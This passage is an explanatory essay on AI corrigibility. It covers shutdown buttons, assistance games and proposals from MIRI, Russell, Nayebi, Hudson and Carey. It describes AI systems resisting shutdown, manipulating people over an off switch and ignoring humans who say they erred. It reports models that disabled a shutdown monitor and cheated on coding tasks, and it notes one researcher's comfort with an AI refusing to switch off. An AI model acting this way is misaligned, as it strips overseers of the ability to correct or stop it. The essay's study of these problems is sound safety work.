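MIRI returned to the problem in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It describes three ways an AI that learns its preferences from people could go wrong. The AI could remove the machinery that adjusts its preferences, or it could manipulate people into expressing preferences that are easy to satisfy. The third is fully updated deference, in which the AI works out in advance where its learning will end up and ignores the "frantically waving humans" who say they made a mistake in setting it up.

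The supplement also explains why a button that swaps one goal for another is harder to build than it sounds. Suppose $U_1$ is "follow instructions" and $U_2$ is "shut down cleanly". An AI that maximises $U_1$ will try to stop anyone from pressing the button. A programmer might combine the two into a single goal that counts $U_1$ if nobody has pressed the button and $U_2$ if somebody has. But then the AI will try to bring about whichever case it expects to score higher in, by preventing the press or by frightening someone into it. Rescaling the goals so that the AI expects 10 points from each removes this incentive only until those expectations change. If a setback lowers the expected score from $U_1$ to 7, the AI gains 3 points by getting someone to press the button. MIRI ran workshops on the problem and says that nobody came up with a really good idea.

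When *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reposted this material on LessWrong, some commenters objected to its picture of an AI as a maximiser of expected utility, pointing out that neither animals nor today's language models behave much like one. A defender replied that the theorems behind this picture are the best available for modelling rational agents. The objection is serious, but it applies to both sides, since Russell's reasons for expecting deference rest on the same picture.

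### Deference that doesn't depend on doubt

Some recent proposals try to make an AI corrigible without relying on what it still has to learn. Nayebi's AI gets a reward for deferring that learning doesn't reduce, so it has the same reason to defer when it is fully updated. Its actions are scored on five goals, which are, from most to least weight, deferring, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Nayebi assumes that developers can train the AI to estimate these scores accurately, and that any new agents it creates will inherit the same scoring.

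Nayebi also extends the guarantee from one round to many, but only if the safety margins between the weights are larger than any difference that all later rounds together could make to the AI's score. By the paper's formulas, this is possible only if each round counts for less than half as much as the one before. An AI that discounts the future so steeply would gain little from the sixth option anyway, because learning first brings its benefits later.

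In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) goes further and has the AI care only about its immediate reward. Hudson objects that the off-switch result requires an AI already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to build, and offers a method that works for nearly any goal. The AI can freely refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown request. Its reward for each action is the value that action would have under the original goal if the AI refused all updates, plus a small bonus if it actually accepts them.

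Hudson's example is an AI that has to cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. It can make a detour to press a button that blocks these requests. With invented values and a bonus of 0.1, its choices look like this:

| The AI's plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| go straight, refuse shutdown | **10** | 10 |
| go straight, accept shutdown | 6 | **10.1** |
| press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
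| press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The AI no longer gains anything by taking the detour, because it gets full credit for the direct route even if someone shuts it down on the way. This works only if the AI keeps caring only about immediate reward and if any way of blocking updates leaves it at least slightly worse off. It also covers only updates sent through channels the designers chose.

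Hudson tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When they knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% of the time with the transformed one. They cheated on about 90% of the tasks with either goal.

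## Whether an AI can be given a correct rule for learning what people want

Alexander won't judge between Russell and Yudkowsky, who know far more than he does. On Astral Codex Ten, he says he thinks their central disagreement is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that can't be corrected. Everything Russell writes makes sense to him if that can't happen, and everything Yudkowsky writes makes sense to him if it can.

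Russell thinks MIRI's example starts the AI with a mistaken prior. He says the AI can become certain that people want paperclips in one of three colours only if its prior gave every other goal a probability of zero. He would start it with a weak prior over many possible goals and have it converge gradually as evidence arrives.

Bayes' rule partly supports him. Suppose the AI gives the true goal a one-in-a-million chance and is almost sure of a rival goal, and each human action it observes is ten times more likely under the true goal. After six observations the two goals are about equally likely, and after nine the true goal is about a thousand times more likely. But if the AI starts by giving a goal a probability of exactly zero, no amount of evidence will raise it.

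But the factor of ten comes from the AI's model of how people behave, and that model can be wrong too. If the model has the ratio inverted, every observation makes the AI more confident in the wrong goal. A broad prior doesn't prevent this, so Russell's answer covers only the prior, which is half of the learning rule.

### A goal that is 0.1% off

Russell also argues that a small error would be tolerable. He considers a prior that rules out people's true utility function $U^*$ but allows a function $U'$ that is 0.1% different, meaning that people get at least 99.9% of the utility they would have had under $U^*$. He thinks that result is still probably far better than they could manage unaided.

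That is hard to dispute as stated, but his 0.1% measures what people lose, and a small difference between two functions can cause a large loss. Suppose people want a thousand things, each taking a thousandth of the budget, and the AI's function leaves one out. People get 99.9% of the possible value if all that matters is how many of the things they have, but they get none of it if the missing thing is breathable air.

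Yudkowsky expects something like the second case. He says that if people give an AI any rule that anybody now knows how to state, the fully updated AI will have a goal so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about. This is a very strong claim because it covers every such rule, and he offers no proof of it in the exchange.

One alignment researcher, commenting online on the same problem, isn't sure that slight errors would be so deadly. People leave a great deal of evidence that they don't want to be murdered, and an AI would need quite a bad model to miss it. The researcher also doubts that a capable AI would stop learning early. If it has a billion years ahead of it, a thousand years is a millionth of its time, so it should study that long to learn even one more fact, provided the fact has more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of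 the outcome. This is a good answer to the worry that the AI will settle for a guess. It doesn't help if the AI misreads what it studies, which the researcher acknowledges as an exception.

### Training the goal into a neural network

All this assumes that developers could give an AI such a goal, and Alexander reports that MIRI doubts anyone knows how. Inverse reinforcement learning has worked in practice, for instance in aerobatic helicopter flight, where researchers wrote a model with a few unknown numbers and estimated them from a skilled pilot's flying. Modern AI systems are instead trained by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a network towards whatever scores well. Alexander sees no natural place in that process for "be uncertain about what people want". Yudkowsky adds that nobody knows how to give such a system even a simple conditional goal, such as making staples if snow is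 purple and paperclips otherwise.

Russell replies that this is true only of some AI based on deep learning. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, uses neural networks to guide an old-fashioned search through possible moves, and its programmers wrote down what counts as winning. Future systems might also combine learning with parts that people can program.

Yudkowsky answers "Fair enough," but says such systems haven't met two requirements. The first is generality. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, seems to pursue its goal in the kind of situation it trained on, but nobody knows whether that would last if the same method produced a general intelligence that built other AIs. The second is having goals about the outside world. Developers can reward a system for making a webcam image look a certain way, but they can't make it care about the actual paperclips in front of the webcam.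 Human judges might be able to teach it that goal, if it could learn from few enough examples and had no way to fool or "smash" the judges.

Since then, Russell and his colleagues have built an assistance game on AlphaZero's design. In *AssistanceZero*, a person and an AI build a house in a Minecraft-like world of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both gain a point each time a block is correctly placed or removed, and both lose a point each time one is incorrectly placed or removed.

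The researchers first tried a standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn to guess the blueprint and to act on the guess at the same time. Early in training, most of what the assistant built was wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. *AssistanceZero* separates guessing from acting. One part of its network estimates the probability of each block type at each location, another predicts what the person will do next, and a search like AlphaZero's uses both to plan.

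The researchers compared it with an assistant that learned by imitating an expert helper, which is roughly how developers begin to turn a language model into a chatbot. The first two columns show results from games with a simulated person, and real players gave the ratings, which are out of 5.

| Assistant | Person's actions | Share of house the assistant built | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 245 | – | – |
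| imitation | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| *AssistanceZero* | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Players were impressed by how it took correction. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would remove the others like them.

So a deep-learning system can represent uncertainty about goals, and doing so makes it a better assistant. But the experiment doesn't make either of Yudkowsky's requirements easier to meet. The world is a small grid that its programmers understand completely, and the goal is an arrangement of blocks. The programmers also supplied the scoring formula and trained the network on houses whose blueprints they had. The test houses were new but came from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the prior is badly wrong.

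### Assistants that use language

*AssistanceZero* ends with a plan for language models. Chat messages would be the moves, and written task descriptions would be the hidden goals. One model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had done the task. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) takes a similar approach. It trains Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to question simulated users, some patient and some impatient, and rewards the model using a stand-in for the user's real utility.

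*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds a reasoning procedure to a language model without changing the model itself. In one test, a user asks for an omelette without mentioning preferences such as non-dairy milk. The model lists several things the user might want and judges how well each fits the conversation. It then generates possible answers to questions it could ask, estimates how much better it could do with each answer, and asks only if the gain outweighs the burden of asking.

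Given examples of other users' preferences, this assistant satisfied 56–59% of a user's preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many questions. In the question-answering test, ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

These assistants can work with a goal stated in plain words, so nobody has to define an omelette in code. That is real progress on making goals refer to things in the outside world. But both projects use software to simulate the user, and they use either a formula or another model's judgement as a substitute for what the user wants. Yudkowsky's condition that nobody can fool the judge applies to those substitutes too.

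The researcher who doubted that slight errors would be deadly also has a more basic objection. In deep learning, the intelligent thing is the program that training finds, and training only constrains what that program does on the training examples. Many programs would meet that constraint, including some that stay uncertain about what people want and some that don't, and developers don't know how to choose between them. Putting a layer of careful reasoning around a language model doesn't determine the goals of the model inside it.

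Russell argues in his talk *AI* (2024) that a system trained to imitate people will probably acquire human goals and pursue them for itself, as when a chatbot tries to persuade someone to marry it. This is the same problem as the robot that wants coffee for itself. He said at the time that assistance games were some distance from replacing ChatGPT.

### Reading wants from behaviour

According to Alexander, MIRI also doubts that an AI can be given a correct rule for learning what people want, even if the training problem were solved, because people don't really have utility functions. Alexander had spent the day writing and deleting drafts while cursing at the keyboard, and he asks whether that makes writing and deleting drafts his "revealed preference". On his worst days, he has wished that the world didn't exist. Assistance games spare people from writing down their preferences, but someone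 still has to write the rules for inferring them from such evidence, and get those rules right the first time.

Russell says Alexander's objection misses the point, and that by the same reasoning computer science has never made any progress. If someone asks you to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, and you write down a method for computing square roots and prove it correct, you have moved the problem up a level, but you have also solved it.

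Yudkowsky mostly agrees. He thinks a rule that could learn all of human preference is almost certainly much simpler than human preference itself, and that looking for one is progress towards a sovereign AI. But nobody knows such a rule, and he doesn't expect it to fit in twenty lines of code. He also thinks the rule wouldn't help with corrigibility.

The weakest part of Russell's comparison is the word "prove". Anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, but an inferred preference can't be checked in a similar way, because the same behaviour fits many preferences.

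Someone who eats cake every evening might want cake and be good at getting what they want, or want to lose weight and have a weak will, or hate cake and always do the opposite of what they want. If all three theories predict cake every evening, another evening of cake doesn't change their probabilities. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in 2018, and showed that favouring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. An AI needs assumptions about how people's actions relate to their wants, which it can't learn from the actions alone.

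The AI could also learn from what people say. The researcher quoted above thinks that a good model of human evidence, including speech, might lead to acceptable results, since people can tell the AI that some futures are terrible. This would surely help, although the AI would still need to recognize when people are lying, joking or wrong about themselves. In his 2024 talk, Russell said that more work was needed to understand how real people fall short of rationality.

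*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* has a small case in which the assumption about behaviour matters even though the prior includes the truth and the person makes no mistakes. A person and a robot are building one of two block structures, A or B. At the next step, someone who wants A has to put a block at the side, while someone who wants B can put it at the side or on top. The person wants A and puts it at the side. The robot assumes that a person who wants B picks either move half the time, so if it began with probability $b$ on A, it now has

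$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ was 0.2, this is only 1/3, and the robot finishes B. Whenever $b$ is below 1/3, the person has no move that stops the robot from finishing B.

The robot does better if it assumes that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would then have put the block on top, because that move rules out A, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants A. This fix changes the robot's model of the person, not its prior, but it works only because the designers knew what was wrong with the model.

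*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) tries to avoid inferring goals. Its method trains a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the design decisions to the human, on the theory that people are better off when they quickly reach a point with many choices. Such an assistant can't get the person's goal wrong. But it still has a goal of its own, and if "many choices" were a poor measure of what helps people, nothing in the method would make the assistant doubt that measure.

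### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017), which MIRI supported, examines how a single programming mistake affects an AI of this kind. In the paper, a robot can take a safe action, worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is either 0 or 1. The human knows $\theta$, but the robot initially considers both values equally likely. The human tells the robot which action to take, and the robot treats this as evidence about $\theta$.

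There is also a 10% chance that the programmers have typed a plus for the minus, so that the robot believes the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$. It has no idea that this could have happened. With the mistake, the risky action looks better than the safe one whatever $\theta$ is, and the robot takes it whatever the human says. Even if the human always gives the best order, the results are these:

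| Robot's formula | $\theta$ | Probability | Robot's action | Worth to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0 | 0.45 | risky | 2 |
| correct | 1 | 0.45 | safe | 1 |
| sign error | 0 | 0.05 | risky | 2 |
| sign error | 1 | 0.05 | risky | −50 |

The average is −1.05, so the human would be better off without the robot. Carey chose the −50, and the average would be positive if the loss were smaller than 29.

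Adding an off switch that the robot may choose to obey changes nothing, because the faulty robot calculates that carrying on is better. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes the robot's beliefs about the human's reward are correct, and this robot's beliefs will never converge on the truth.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down when told to. The human can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one. A working robot scores 1 and a faulty one scores 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the human can stop it, it will, because it knows that people sometimes give the wrong order. It then scores −50 again, which makes the average negative.

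Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably fix this. If the reward is large, even a robot that works properly switches itself off, and the human gets nothing. Carey also tries a reward equal to what the robot would have expected from carrying on. That works if the detour leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the robot slightly better off, for instance because it can reuse parts of the shutdown button. Hudson's more recent scheme depends on a similar condition.

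A toy model can't show how likely such mistakes are. Carey argues that they are likely because no computer can reason about every possible set of values, so programmers will have to use shortcuts, and every shortcut has to be free of bugs and misunderstandings.

### Opinion at CHAI

One of Russell's doctoral students at CHAI replied to Alexander's post and agreed more with Yudkowsky. The student shared both of MIRI's doubts and thought that assistance games have a very thin margin of error, because they fail when the designers get the prior or the updating wrong, which is exactly when people need the AI to listen. The student preferred to read the off-switch game as an explanation of why people want corrigible AI, and did not think anyone should implement it as it stands. Another CHAI student had informally surveyed their fellow students, and two-thirds agreed more with Yudkowsky than with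 Russell, though the reply doesn't give the number of respondents. The student who replied added that Russell's real views are more nuanced than the exchange suggests, and that he has thought a lot about how to keep an AI correctable throughout.

The researcher who doubted that slight errors would be deadly is more comfortable with an AI that refuses to switch off, provided its model of people is right. Similarly, parents who care about their toddler don't kill themselves because the child, in a rage, wishes them dead. This researcher doesn't work on assistance games either, mainly because they fit deep learning badly. If thin safety margins were the only problem, the researcher would want a large part of the field to work on assistance games while others looked for an approach that tolerates more error.

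Russell hasn't given up on the approach. In a January 2026 interview, he said that he and his colleagues had a theoretical framework for building AI that provably benefits people. But he regrets having introduced the term "alignment" in 2014, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of his October interview with The Information. He thinks it is a mistake to treat alignment as a single job, after which people can leave the system to run by itself. He also wants governments to certify AI models before release, as they do with passenger aircraft.
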